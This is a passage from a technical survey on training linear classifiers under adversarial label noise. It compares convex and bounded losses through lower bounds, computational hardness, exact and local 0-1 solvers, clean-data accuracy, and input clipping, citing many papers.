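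The table gives the resulting rates and, ignoring constants, their ratios to opt. A sigmoid loss achieves O(opt) in every row.

| Inputs | Error of any convex loss is at least of order | Multiple of opt at opt = 1% | Multiple of opt at opt = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Log-concave | opt·log(1/opt) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | opt^(1-1/s) | 4.6 | 21.5 |

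The bound for Gaussian inputs applies to the standard Gaussian. The bounds in the other two rows each apply to a particular distribution of the kind listed, not to all of them.

### The gap at a noise rate of 1%

A factor of 2 or 5 means little when both sides of the comparison omit constants, and the constants in these proofs are enormous. For Gaussian inputs, the stationary-point argument guarantees an angle below 90 degrees only if opt is less than about one in four billion. The lower bound is even less informative at realistic noise rates. Opt must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰ before the bound guarantees that a convex minimiser disagrees with w\* on a share of inputs larger than opt. When opt is 1%, the disagreement it guarantees is less than 0.1% of inputs. The theorems prove that the gap exists and widens as noise becomes rarer, but they don't prove that the gap is large enough to matter at 1% noise.

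The previous section split the logistic loss into -t/2 and a part that does not depend on the label. On Gaussian inputs, the average of the second part depends only on the length of w, so -t/2 alone determines the direction of the minimiser. Logistic regression therefore points along the average of y·x, the same direction as the unhinged loss gives.

The adversary picks a direction u at right angles to w\* and flips the label of every input x for which |u·x| > 2.33 and u·x has the opposite sign to w\*·x. The flipped labels make up 1% of the total. They change the average of y·x, measured along w\* and u, from (0.798, 0) to (0.782, 0.053). The classifier turns by 3.9 degrees, and its predictions disagree with the correct labels on 2.2% of inputs.

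We can compare the ramp loss on the same scale if its band is 20 times as wide as opt, as in the earlier example with σ = 0.2.

| opt | Logistic loss under these flips, as a multiple of opt | Ramp loss at any stationary point near w\*, under any flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 3.2 | at most 1.7 |
| 0.0001% | 3.9 | at most 1.7 |

At 1% noise, the bounded loss reduces the error by perhaps half a percentage point in the worst case. The ratio between the two losses' errors grows very slowly as the noise falls, and by the time it reaches 2 both errors are tiny. The logistic loss also can't do much worse than this on similar data. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2008 that the average of y·x has error O(opt·√log(1/opt)) when inputs are uniform on a sphere, which matches the rate of the Gaussian lower bound. Someone with roughly Gaussian data and a few bad labels therefore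 has little reason to abandon logistic regression because of this theorem. The case for the bounded loss is stronger when the inputs have heavy tails.

### How close convex training can come

The lower bound doesn't show how well convex losses do on well-behaved inputs. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, gave the first guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss under adversarial label noise. The guarantee is an error of about √opt + ε, ignoring logarithms, for log-concave and many other input distributions. When opt is 1%, √opt is 10%.

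Their proof uses a soft margin, meaning the share of inputs that lie within a distance γ of the best boundary. Take the best classifier, scaled so that its weight vector has length V. Its average loss has three sources:

- The mislabelled examples contribute an amount of order V·opt, because the loss grows in proportion to the score.
- The examples within γ of the boundary contribute at most their share of the data, which is about 2γ or less for log-concave inputs.
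- The remaining examples contribute at most φ(Vγ), which becomes negligible when V is somewhat larger than 1/γ.

With V close to 1/γ, the total is about opt/γ + 2γ. Choosing γ near √opt balances the two terms and makes the total proportional to √opt. If no inputs lie within some fixed γ of the boundary, the middle term disappears and the error is about opt/γ, consistent with the bound (B + 1)ν in the third section.

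By the same calculation, capping the loss would keep the first term to at most the cap times opt, whatever the value of V, so V could grow until the other two terms vanished. Frei and colleagues make this point and add that someone would still have to prove that gradient descent can minimise the bounded loss. Their result left a wide gap between √opt and the lower bound of opt·√log(1/opt), and they asked which could be improved.

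*Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) answered that question for the logistic loss. It gives a well-behaved distribution in the plane on which the global minimiser has an error of at least √opt/(60π). The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate. Two small squares of mislabelled examples, which make up a fraction opt of the data, stop the weight vector w from growing much longer than 1/√opt. At that length, correctly labelled examples within about √opt of the boundary still have a noticeable loss. The distribution has extra examples there, in the upper half on the positive side and the lower half on the negative side. Minimising the loss tilts the boundary to raise their scores, although they are already on the correct side. As with the other lower bounds, the constant is small, so the bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about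 0.003%.

This distribution's density jumps as one moves around a circle centred on the origin. Ji and colleagues prove that the jump is essential. If the density changes gradually with the angle, logistic regression achieves an error of O(opt) on bounded inputs, and O(opt) up to logarithmic factors on light-tailed inputs. This covers Gaussian inputs, because their density doesn't change with the angle.

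For densities that do jump, they add a second convex step:

1. Run logistic regression, which gives a direction v at an angle of order √opt to w\*, up to logarithms.
2. Starting from v, use stochastic gradient descent to minimise max(0, -t), the hinge loss shifted so that every correct prediction has zero loss. Allow only vectors w with w·v of at least 1.

The shifted loss removes the reward for raising the scores of examples that are already correct, which had tilted the boundary. On its own it would be useless because w = 0 has zero loss, but the restriction in step 2 excludes that solution and keeps the problem convex. The second step reduces the error from about √opt to O(opt) + ε when inputs are bounded, and to O(opt·log(1/opt)) + ε when their tails are light. It needs about d/ε² examples, compared with d/ε⁴ for the sigmoid method. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 100,000 instead of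 a billion.

On bounded, well-behaved inputs, two convex steps match the sigmoid's error up to a constant, with a better guarantee on the amount of data needed. This is consistent with the lower bound, which rules out minimising one fixed convex loss and relies on distant inputs for its extra logarithm. Ji and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of convex steps can reach O(opt) + ε when inputs are unbounded. Earlier methods reach that error in a number of rounds that grows like log(1/opt), where each round concentrates on examples near the current boundary. *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) reaches it with Perceptron-style updates in stages.

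*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* applies a related technique to a different kind of noise. The algorithm divides each example's piecewise linear loss by the example's distance from a previous guess at the boundary. That guess is fixed while w changes, so each loss in the sequence is convex, and the sequence as a whole can imitate the 0-1 loss. Dividing by the distance from the current boundary would turn the loss into a shifted copy of the 0-1 loss, but the result would not be convex.

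The lower bound also assumes that the score is linear in x. In *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026) minimise a logistic loss over polynomials of degree about 1/ε², with penalties that keep the polynomial from varying in too many directions. They then discard the polynomial and search for the best linear classifier among the few directions in which it varied most. On Gaussian inputs, this classifier has an error of opt + ε, with no constant factor multiplying opt. But the running time grows like d^(C/ε²) for a constant C, so the method is practical only for coarse accuracy. For the weaker target of O(opt) + ε, they still list the sigmoid method among the best available.

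### Altered inputs, offsets and other distributions

The theorem assumes that the attacker does not change the inputs, and its conclusion about stationary points can fail if the attacker changes even one. The sigmoid's slope at t = 0 has magnitude 1/(4σ), and an example's contribution to the slope of the loss as w rotates is also proportional to the example's distance from the origin. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, σ = 0.1, and the attacker moves one example along the boundary of a bad classifier to a distance M from the origin. That example contributes up to M/400 to the slope of the average loss at that classifier, while the clean examples contribute about 0.32. Once M exceeds about 130, the attacker can create a local minimum near the bad classifier. Because the loss is bounded, the example can still change the average loss by at most 1/1,000, so the global minimum is about as safe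 as before, but gradient descent is no longer guaranteed to get near it.

The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers with an offset b. The usual fix, adding a constant feature to every input, doesn't work because such a feature violates the theorem's conditions on the inputs. *Learning General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise via Online Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) states that minimising a single sigmoid loss fails when b is not zero. Its replacement method works for Gaussian inputs and uses a sequence of non-convex losses, each applied only to a band of examples that may lie far from the boundary.

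With clean labels and the correct w, every example in a thin band parallel to the boundary has the same label, so position along the band carries no information about the label. If w is wrong, position and label are correlated in some band. An adversary with a small budget can hide this correlation in many bands but not all. In each round, the algorithm finds a band that reveals an error and uses it to correct w. It reaches O(opt) error with about d/ε² examples and a number of rounds polynomial in log(1/ε). The only earlier polynomial-time method with this guarantee, from 2018, is more complicated but also tolerates a fraction of altered inputs.

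The argument doesn't extend to arbitrary input distributions because, according to the 2020 paper on Massart noise, for any loss there are distributions with stationary points far from the correct rule. The theorem also doesn't cover data made of yes-or-no features. If each feature is +1 or -1, the projection onto two features consists of four points, so it has no density.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first polynomial-time method for such data with an error bound of the form opt^(1/c) + ε, assuming that all combinations of features are equally likely. It tolerates an adversary who alters inputs as well as labels. The method first identifies the few most influential features and learns their weights separately. The combined effect of the remaining features is then close to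 Gaussian, so minimising a convex hinge-type loss is enough to find their weights. The proof gives c = 25, although the researchers think a smaller value may be possible. With c = 25, the bound is below 50% only when opt is less than about 3 in 100 million, even if its hidden constant is 1.

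## What do bounded losses cost in computation and in accuracy on clean data?

Gradient descent on a sigmoid loss finds a good classifier when the inputs are well behaved, as the previous section showed. On other data, the bound that limits an attacker's influence also removes the gradient that descent methods follow.

On the twenty examples from the second section, with one positive moved to x = 39, gradient descent on the ramp loss stops immediately if it starts from w = 2, b = 0. This starting rule gets only the moved example right. The other nineteen all have t = -2, so the total ramp loss is 38, compared with 2 for the clean rule. The ramp loss is flat below t = -1, so small changes to w and b leave the total at 38, and the gradient is zero. The hinge total at the same point is 57, and it falls at a rate of 19 per unit as w decreases.

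A sigmoid loss is never exactly flat, but it is nearly flat far from t = 0. With σ = 0.1, the slope of the plain sigmoid has magnitude 2.5 at t = 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at t = -2. The 0-1 loss has zero slope everywhere except at its jump, where the slope is undefined.

### How hard is it to minimise mistakes?

A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty in general, because minimising the number of mistakes is NP-hard. Freund (2009), in *A more robust boosting algorithm*, cites a proof that even coming within any factor smaller than 2 of the fewest possible mistakes is NP-hard. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2009 for data with yes-or-no features. Even if some linear classifier gets 99% of the examples right, no polynomial-time method can always find one that gets 51% right, unless P = NP.

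That result also makes the capped surrogates hard to minimise. Suppose a loss in the monotone family has cap d and tends to zero as t grows. Scaling up the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes brings its total loss to at most about d times its number of mistakes. Every mistake adds at least 1 to the total loss, so the global minimiser makes at most d times the fewest possible mistakes. The ramp loss has cap 2, so a fast method that always minimised it would guarantee about 2% error whenever 1% was achievable, and the 2009 result rules this out unless P = NP.

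These proofs use contrived data, in which correct examples may lie very close to the boundary. A margin doesn't remove the hardness. The third section compared a learner's error with ν, the share of examples that the best w of length at most B leaves with t below 1. Ben-David and colleagues recall two results about reaching an error of ν + ε:

- Unless P = NP, no method that outputs a linear classifier can do it in time polynomial in both B and 1/ε.
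- Under a cryptographic assumption, no method can do it in that time even if it may output any kind of rule.

Efficient methods can do slightly better than the hinge loss's bound of (B + 1)ν. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2011 algorithm by Long and Servedio whose bound is smaller by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of B. That algorithm does not output a linear classifier, and in 2012 Ben-David and colleagues left open whether a method that does could match its bound.

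If the inputs are Gaussian, an error of O(opt) is achievable in polynomial time, as the sigmoid method shows, but reaching opt + ε still takes much more computation. Most of the evidence comes from the statistical-query model, in which an algorithm has no access to individual examples and each query returns the average of a chosen function over the distribution, accurate to within a chosen tolerance. Gradient descent on large batches fits this description. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved in 2021 that reaching opt + ε in this model requires either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as fine as d^(-c/ε²), for d features and some constant c. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren proved a nearly matching bound for all algorithms in 2023, assuming that learning with errors, a problem from lattice cryptography, has no subexponential-time solution. The running time of Tikhonov and Vasilyan's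 method is therefore close to the best these bounds allow.

### Exact solvers

Most of this hardness comes from the number of features. With D features, the learner needs to consider only boundaries that pass through D of the N training examples, because any other boundary can shift until it touches D examples without any of the rest changing sides. Nguyen and Sanner (2013), in *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, used this observation to search for the classifier with the fewest mistakes, starting with sets of examples near a support vector machine's boundary.

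*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) proved that the search always finds the optimum if no D + 1 examples lie on the same boundary. It also halved the work by checking each boundary in only one orientation. This is enough because if a boundary makes l mistakes on the N - D examples not on it, reversing its predictions makes N - D - l mistakes. The algorithm takes time of order N^(D+1) for a fixed D.

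With 150 examples and three features, there are 551,300 sets to check, and He and Little give a worst-case time of 1.2 seconds. With four features, doubling the number of examples multiplies the time by about 32, and their timing tests stopped at 200 examples. Park and colleagues' heart data had 86 examples and about 60 features, which gives roughly 7 × 10²¹ sets to check.

Branch and bound, Nguyen and Sanner's other exact method, decides for each example whether the classifier will get it right:

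1. Train a support vector machine and record its number of mistakes as the best so far.
2. Take the undecided example furthest from that machine's boundary, and first try leaving its prediction unchanged.
3. Work out what follows. Any example inside the convex hull of examples predicted positive must be positive too, and likewise for negatives.
4. Abandon the branch if its mistakes already equal the best so far, or if its decisions contradict each other.
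5. Otherwise continue, and later return to try the opposite decision.

If Nguyen and Sanner's method finishes, it has found the optimum. If it runs out of time, it returns the best classifier found so far, which is never worse on the training data than the support vector machine. He and Little extrapolate that in the worst case it could take 317 years on 150 examples with three features, but it can find good classifiers well before it finishes. In Nguyen and Sanner's tests on 683 breast cancer records, it cut the support vector machine's 18 training mistakes to 10 in under four seconds. They stopped it after five minutes, before it had proved that 10 was optimal.

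Mixed integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. *Support Vector Machines with the Ramp Loss and the Hard Margin Loss* (Brooks, 2011) gives such formulations for the ramp loss, which is capped at 2. Each example has a variable that is either 0 or 1. If it is 0, the example's loss is its hinge loss, which must be at most 2. If it is 1, the loss is 2 regardless of the example's position. Once these variables are fixed, finding w and b is a convex problem, but N examples allow 2^N settings. The solver rules out most of them using lower bounds on the total being minimized, which it gets by letting the variables take fractional values.

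These solvers are still improving. *Support vector machines with the hard-margin loss* (2025) studies a loss that assigns the same penalty to every example with t below 1. Its method adds constraints specifying that certain groups of examples cannot all meet the margin. It solved 117 of 873 benchmark data sets to optimality for the first time. On the hardest data sets, it halved the average gap between the best solution found and the best lower bound proved.

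### Local methods

Larger data sets require methods that aim only for a local minimum. One such method, the convex–concave procedure, relies on the fact that the ramp loss is a difference of two convex functions, max(0, 1 - t) - max(0, -1 - t). Collobert, Sinz and colleagues used it in 2006 to train support vector machines with the ramp loss.

1. Minimise the hinge loss.
2. Mark every example with t below -1.
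3. For marked examples, replace the second function by its tangent, which turns their loss into max(2, 1 + t). Minimise the new total, which is convex.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the marks stop changing.

The ramp total never rises from one round to the next. Moving the boundary towards a marked example no longer lowers its loss, so the procedure works well if the hinge solution already has the bad examples far on the wrong side. On the moved-point data it gets stuck at the hinge solution, as gradient descent did. Step 2 marks the nine misclassified positives, and each then has a loss of at least 2, so the total cannot fall below 18. It is already 18, so the procedure ends in the first round.

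Other methods use the ramp loss's piecewise linear shape. Huang, Shi and Suykens (2014), in *Ramp Loss Linear Programming Support Vector Machine*, penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which keeps the whole objective piecewise linear and makes a local minimum easier to find. Carrizosa, Nogales-Gómez and Romero Morales, in *Heuristic Approaches for Support Vector Machines with the Ramp Loss*, use an integer program to choose a smaller set of examples and then train an ordinary support vector machine on it. Their method handled much larger data sets than earlier work had, but it is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

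**Coordinate descent on the 0-1 loss** needs no gradient. In *Stochastic coordinate descent for 01 loss and its sensitivity to adversarial attacks*, Xie, Xue and Roshan start from a random w of length 1 and change one weight at a time. After each change, they sort the examples by w·x and look for the best b among the gaps between neighbouring values. They keep the change if it lowers the average of the two class error rates. The steps are very large because a small one may not move the boundary past any example, which would leave the loss unchanged. To escape local minima, they run the search repeatedly on random subsets containing 75% of the data, restart it 100 times, and keep the best classifier. With one feature, w can only be 1 or -1, so this search easily finds the clean rule on the moved-point data, but it has no such guarantee with many features.

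**Smoothing with a shrinking width** uses a wide sigmoid at first, which has few local minima, and then narrows it towards the 0-1 loss. Nguyen and Sanner start from the support vector machine's solution and use widths of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, starting each later width from the previous solution.

Smoothing alone doesn't help gradient descent on the moved-point data, whatever the width. Going from w = 2 to the clean rule changes the moved example from correctly classified to misclassified, so it must pass through t = 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. At that point the example pushes w upwards with a strength of 39/(4σ), because it lies at x = 39. The other nineteen examples lie at distance 1, so together they push back with at most 19/(4σ). Gradient descent with small steps therefore never crosses that point.

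Nguyen and Sanner add a second stage for such cases. When descent stops, they try changing the weights one at a time by increasing amounts, up to 8 in either direction at first, and resume descent if the loss falls. On the moved-point data, changing w from 1/19 to -4 while leaving b at -20/19, its value in the hinge solution, cuts the total ramp loss from 18 to 2. This search may miss an improvement that requires changing several weights together. On seven public data sets, the whole method took between 0.4 and 4.3 seconds, while a support vector machine took at most 0.54 seconds.

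**Non-convex boosting** also narrows its loss during training. Freund's algorithm, RobustBoost, builds a weighted vote of simple rules using an S-shaped loss whose width falls from about 2.5 to 0.1 as a "time" variable runs from 0 to 1. The user sets an error goal ε and a target margin θ. Each round has three steps:

1. Weight each example by the slope of the current loss at its margin value. Examples far on the wrong side get almost no weight, so the algorithm in effect gives up on them.
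2. Find a simple rule that does better than chance on the weighted examples.
3. Solve two equations for the new rule's voting weight and the advance in time. The total loss must stay the same, and the new rule must have no remaining correlation with the reweighted labels, unless time has run out.

The average loss starts at ε and stays there. By time 1 the loss function is close to a step at θ, so only about a fraction ε of the training examples can have margins below θ. But if ε is too low, training may never reach time 1.

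Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, show that RobustBoost's accuracy can depend heavily on its parameter ε. On a version of Long and Servedio's data with 20% of labels flipped, RobustBoost made no errors on the true training labels when ε was 22%, but got 34% of them wrong when ε was 18%. Users rarely know the noise rate, so Cheamanunkul and colleagues suggest starting with ε = 0 and raising it slightly whenever training stalls.

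### The ramp loss as a robust version of the 0-1 loss

The ramp loss is a convenient compromise between the hinge and 0-1 losses. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that a version of it also follows from minimising the error rate on the worst distribution an adversary can produce by moving training examples an average distance of at most ε, without changing labels.

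1. Fix a classifier, and let r be an example's distance from the boundary if it is correct and 0 if it is a mistake. The adversary can turn a correct example into a mistake by moving it a distance r.
2. The best attack moves the closest correct examples first. With 100 examples and ε = 0.01, the adversary has a total distance of 1 to spend, which is enough for two examples at distance 0.5.
3. By linear programming duality, the worst-case error equals the minimum over s > 0 of εs plus the average of max(0, 1 - s·r).
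4. Doubling w and b doesn't change the predictions, so the length of w can play the part of s. Then s·r equals t for correct examples and 0 for mistakes, and the objective becomes ε‖w‖ plus the average of min(1, max(0, 1 - t)).

The loss in step 4 is a ramp that falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. It belongs to the monotone family and is capped at 1, so by the argument in the second section, its global minimiser without the penalty makes at most 2*a* mistakes when *a* examples of separable data are altered, compared with 3*a* for the ramp capped at 2. However, the theorem on random label flips doesn't cover this loss because it isn't symmetric. Its values at t and -t add up to 2 at t = 0 but to 1 once t passes 1.

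The equivalence itself gives no protection against a distant training example. On the moved-point data, the attacker moved one example out of twenty by 40, an average of 2 per example. To cover that attack, ε must be at least 2, but an adversary with that budget could also push every example across the clean rule's boundary, which is 1 away. The guarantee is therefore more useful against small shifts in many examples than against a large shift in one.

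Ho-Nguyen and Wright then tested whether the non-convexity matters in practice. They smoothed the corners of the ramp, replaced the penalty with one on the squared length of w, and generated separable data from two Gaussian distributions and a Laplace distribution, with 5 to 40 features. For each setting, they used ten data sets and trained on each from 20 random starting points. Once the training set was large enough, all 20 starts led to the same classifier on every data set. The required size grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. This is strong evidence of a single minimum for such data, although 20 starts cannot prove it.

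They prove it in a special case, where b = 0, a linear rule w\* gives every label, and the distribution of inputs is continuous and looks the same in every direction. The expected ramp loss with the squared penalty then has only one stationary point, which points along w\*. At any stationary point, the average of y·x over the examples with t between 0 and 1 must point along w to balance the penalty. If w isn't aligned with w\*, those examples fill a strip that w\*'s boundary cuts off at one end. Reflecting the strip across the direction of w cancels the part near the cut, and what remains lies entirely on one side, so the average doesn't point along w. The proof assumes correct labels and an unlimited sample, so it explains why training is easy on clean data of this kind but doesn't rule out an attacker creating a bad minimum.

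### What a cap loses on clean data

Even a learner that finds the global minimum may lose accuracy because the loss is capped. The 0-1 loss usually has many tied minimisers. On the twenty examples before the attack, w = -1 with any b strictly between -1 and 1 gives zero mistakes. A learner that chose b = 0.99 would misclassify a new negative at x = 0.9, whereas a support vector machine puts the boundary midway between the two classes.

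In Xue, Xie and Roshan's experiments on simulated data (*Robust binary classification with the 01 loss*, 2020), the search stopped as soon as it reached zero mistakes, which left the boundary close to one class. They train 100 classifiers from different random seeds and take a majority vote, but the result is no longer a linear classifier. Ho-Nguyen and Wright's objective keeps the classifier linear and uses the margin to choose among those with equally few mistakes. They prove that for a small enough ε, its solution makes the fewest possible training mistakes and, among the classifiers that do so, has the largest margin on the correctly classified examples.

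A cap also makes the learner ignore informative examples. With Gaussian inputs and a ramp whose sloping part has width 0.1, only 4% of examples fall in that part, as the previous section showed, so about 40 examples out of 1,000 determine the gradient. The 0-1 loss is an extreme case. Kim and Pollard proved in 1990 that when the classes overlap smoothly, the direction that minimises mistakes approaches its limit with an error of order n^(-1/3), compared with n^(-1/2) for logistic regression. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. However, logistic regression may approach a worse limit if its model of the probabilities is wrong. The slower rate comes from the step in the 0-1 loss, and a sigmoid or ramp loss of fixed width avoids it.

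A bounded loss limits the influence of unusual genuine examples as well as tampered ones. If a rare arrhythmia produced readings far on the wrong side of the boundary, those readings would have little effect on where the learner placed the boundary.

Switching from logistic regression to a bounded loss can also mean losing probability estimates, because symmetric losses such as the sigmoid and the ramp capped at 2 don't provide them. Someone switching from a support vector machine has no such estimates to lose, because the hinge loss has the same best score, 1, for every input more likely to be positive than negative.

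Squaring the plain sigmoid with σ = 1 gives a loss that stays below 1 and avoids this defect. Suppose an input is positive with probability p, and write q = 1/(1 + exp(-a)) for a score a. The expected loss is then p(1 - q)² + (1 - p)q², which is lowest at q = p, so the score converts directly into a probability. SavageBoost, a boosting method from 2008, uses a loss of this form. However, squaring removes the symmetry of the plain sigmoid loss.

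### Measured accuracy without tampering

Bounded losses reduce training mistakes. The table shows how many Nguyen and Sanner counted on public data sets without added noise. They stopped branch and bound after 300 seconds, so its counts may not be optimal.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Shrinking sigmoid | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
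| Breast | 683 | 10 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 10 |
| Liver | 345 | 6 | 99 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,473 | 9 | 464 | 468 | 418 | 459 |
| Heart | 270 | 13 | 39 | 39 | 27 | 25 |
| Indian liver | 583 | 10 | 154 | 154 | 146 | 148 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | 166 | 166 | 156 | 161 |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the heart data, removing 12 of 39 training mistakes did not clearly improve accuracy on new examples. Nguyen and Sanner state, without giving figures, that the shrinking sigmoid performed on par with the convex methods on held-out data when they added no outliers.

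He and Little are more optimistic, arguing that exact solutions generalise better and that their results refute the belief that such solutions overfit. The table shows four of their data sets, with accuracy averaged over five training/test splits.

| Examples | Features | Training accuracy, exact 0-1 | Training accuracy, support vector machine | Test accuracy, exact 0-1 | Test accuracy, support vector machine |
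|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 3 | 77.4% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 71.2% |
| 72 | 5 | 81.8% | 71.9% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| 89 | 6 | 95.5% | 92.1% | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| 704 | 2 | 96.9% | 96.8% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

On the data set with 72 examples, the exact solution's advantage shrinks from almost 10 points in training to 1.3 points in testing, where the standard deviation across splits is more than 5 points. With 89 examples, the exact solution does worse. He and Little also cite a bound on the difference between training and test error, but for 72 examples and five features that bound allows a difference of about 46 percentage points even if its hidden constant is 1. Their figures are good evidence that exact minimisation does not greatly reduce test accuracy on small problems, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

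The broadest comparison is by Xie and colleagues, who tested coordinate descent on 52 public data sets. The mean test error was 13.5% for the 0-1 loss and 13.2% for a support vector machine with a tuned penalty, and the medians were 11.8% and 10.3%. The difference between the means was not significant (t-test, p = 0.53). The average reduction in accuracy is therefore probably small, although the difference may be much larger on individual data sets.

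Xue and colleagues write that earlier 0-1 solvers lacked "on-par test accuracy with convex solvers on real data", but they give no figures for this, and some earlier results suggest otherwise. *Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Zhai and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that reduces the 0-1 loss directly and then enlarges the margins, and reports consistently better results than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on a collection of benchmarks. There is better evidence that earlier solvers were slow. Xue and colleagues ran Nguyen and Sanner's branch-and-bound code for several hours, and it did not finish.

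With their own solver, a single 0-1 classifier was about one percentage point less accurate than the support vector machine at telling apart two classes of images, but the vote of 100 such classifiers was more accurate. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images, the single classifier was right 81% of the time on average, the vote 83%, and the support vector machine 82%. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 75%, 80% and 76%. Training the 100 classifiers for CIFAR-10 took 1.74 hours, compared with about 11 seconds for the support vector machine.

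## When is a convex loss robust enough?

A support vector machine trains in seconds on data that took the 0-1 solvers of the previous section hours, so it is useful to know when its loss is safe to use. The attack that broke every convex loss with one example required a feature with no limits. On the twenty-example data set, the hinge loss failed only once the moved example lay beyond x = 19. Many real features have limits. A heart rate of 1,000 beats per minute is impossible, and a learner can replace any such reading with the highest plausible one before training.

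### Limits on inputs and weights

Suppose the learner clips x to [-R, R]. The clean data are again ten positives at x = -1 and ten negatives at x = +1, and the attacker moves k positives to x = R. The clean rule then has a total hinge loss of k(R + 1). It remains the minimiser while this total is below 20, the loss of the all-zero classifier.

| Clipping limit R | Hinge loss of each moved example, clean rule | Moved positives that break the hinge loss | Moved positives that break the ramp loss |
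|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| none | no limit | 1 | 5 |

With a limit of 5, the hinge loss is almost as robust as the ramp loss here, and with a limit of 2 it is more robust. Once half of the positives have moved, the ramp loss is the same whether the learner fits the moved half or the half that stayed. The hinge loss also increases with distance on the wrong side, and a rule that fits the examples at x = 2 leaves the ones at x = -1 much further on that side. This advantage could reverse on other data sets.

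With many features, the learner also needs a limit on the weights. Suppose every input has length at most 1, b is zero, and some rule puts every clean example on the correct side of the boundary, at least γ away from it. As in the third section, where B stood for 1/γ, limiting w to length 1/γ caps the hinge loss at 1 + 1/γ. By the counting argument for capped losses, if the attacker replaces a fraction ρ of the examples, the minimiser misclassifies at most (2 + 1/γ)ρ of the originals. But when γ is 0.01, replacing 1% of the examples makes this bound useless, because it then exceeds 100%.

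Clipping helps only if the attacker can't influence the limits. If the learner instead rescales the data by their smallest and largest values, moving one example to x = 39 squeezes the clean positives and negatives to -1 and -0.9 on a scale from -1 to 1. The limits therefore have to come from knowledge of the sensor or from records that nobody has tampered with. Clipping each feature separately also still lets the attacker add long examples, since an example at the limit R in all d features has length R√d. Dividing each example by its length avoids this. It never changes the sign of w·x, but it can change the sign of w·x + b, so it may spoil a data set that needs an offset. The learner must also apply the same transformation to new inputs.

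An attacker who knows the allowed range can place every altered example at its edge, all in the same direction and with the wrong label. These examples pass a range check, and their effects add up.

### When clean examples outweigh corrupted ones

The counting bound guarantees an error of ε only if ρ is below roughly εγ. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, cites a 2011 proof by Long and Servedio that no convex loss can tolerate corruption above this order if we know only that the clean data has a margin. Talwar therefore adds an assumption about where the clean examples lie and proves that the hinge loss then tolerates far more corruption.

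The assumption is that few examples are isolated. For any unit vector v, each clean example has a value y(v·x), its signed distance from the boundary that v defines. For all but a fraction β of the clean examples, at least a fraction c of the clean data must have values within γ/2 of that example's value. Talwar calls the band containing these neighbours a "dense pancake".

The argument depends on the corrupted examples only through a number P, the greatest length of the sum of the vectors y·x over any subset of those examples. If these vectors all have length 1 and point the same way, P equals the number of corrupted examples. P is smaller when they point in many directions, because much of the sum cancels.

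The proof shows that the trained w cannot misclassify an example that has enough clean neighbours. This version is slightly simpler than Talwar's and gives a worse constant:

1. Suppose w misclassifies a clean example z. Its signed distance is at most 0, so its neighbours' distances are at most γ/2. Since w has length at most 1/γ, each neighbour has t of at most 1/2.
2. Move w in a straight line towards w\*, the vector of length 1/γ that gives every clean example a t of at least 1. Each neighbour's t has to rise by at least 1/2 along the way, so its hinge loss starts to fall at a rate of at least 1/2.
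3. No other clean example's loss starts to rise. Those with t below 1 are improving, and the rest are on the flat part of the hinge.
4. The path has length at most 2/γ, so the total loss on the corrupted examples rises at a rate of at most 2P/γ.
5. If z has m clean neighbours and m/2 is greater than 2P/γ, the total loss falls as w starts to move. Then w was not the minimiser, which is a contradiction.

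So the trained classifier labels z correctly whenever P is below γm/4. Talwar's own proof raises this threshold to about 0.87γm. This guarantee does not depend on the total loss, so the classifier can be accurate even if its loss on the corrupted examples is very large. Talwar also notes that the neighbour condition needs to hold only in the direction of the w that training returns, which a user could check on a clean validation set.

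An example shows the size of the gain. There are 10,000 features and two classes that are mirror images of each other, each Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, and the margin is 0.15. The vectors y·x then form one cluster. In any direction, all but 0.02% of them lie within 0.0375 of the centre, and so within 0.075 of one another. Ignoring sampling error, minimizing the hinge loss keeps the error below 0.02% even if an attacker has replaced about 11% of the examples with inputs of length 1. The counting bound guarantees the same error only if the attacker has replaced no more than about 0.002% of the examples.

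But this example is very easy, because every clean point lies at least 15 standard deviations from the boundary. A small class also gets less protection than the example suggests. If arrhythmias make up 1% of the data and their vectors y·x lie apart from the others, c is about 0.01 for them, and the tolerated fraction falls by a factor of about 100.

### How much corruption the hinge loss tolerates

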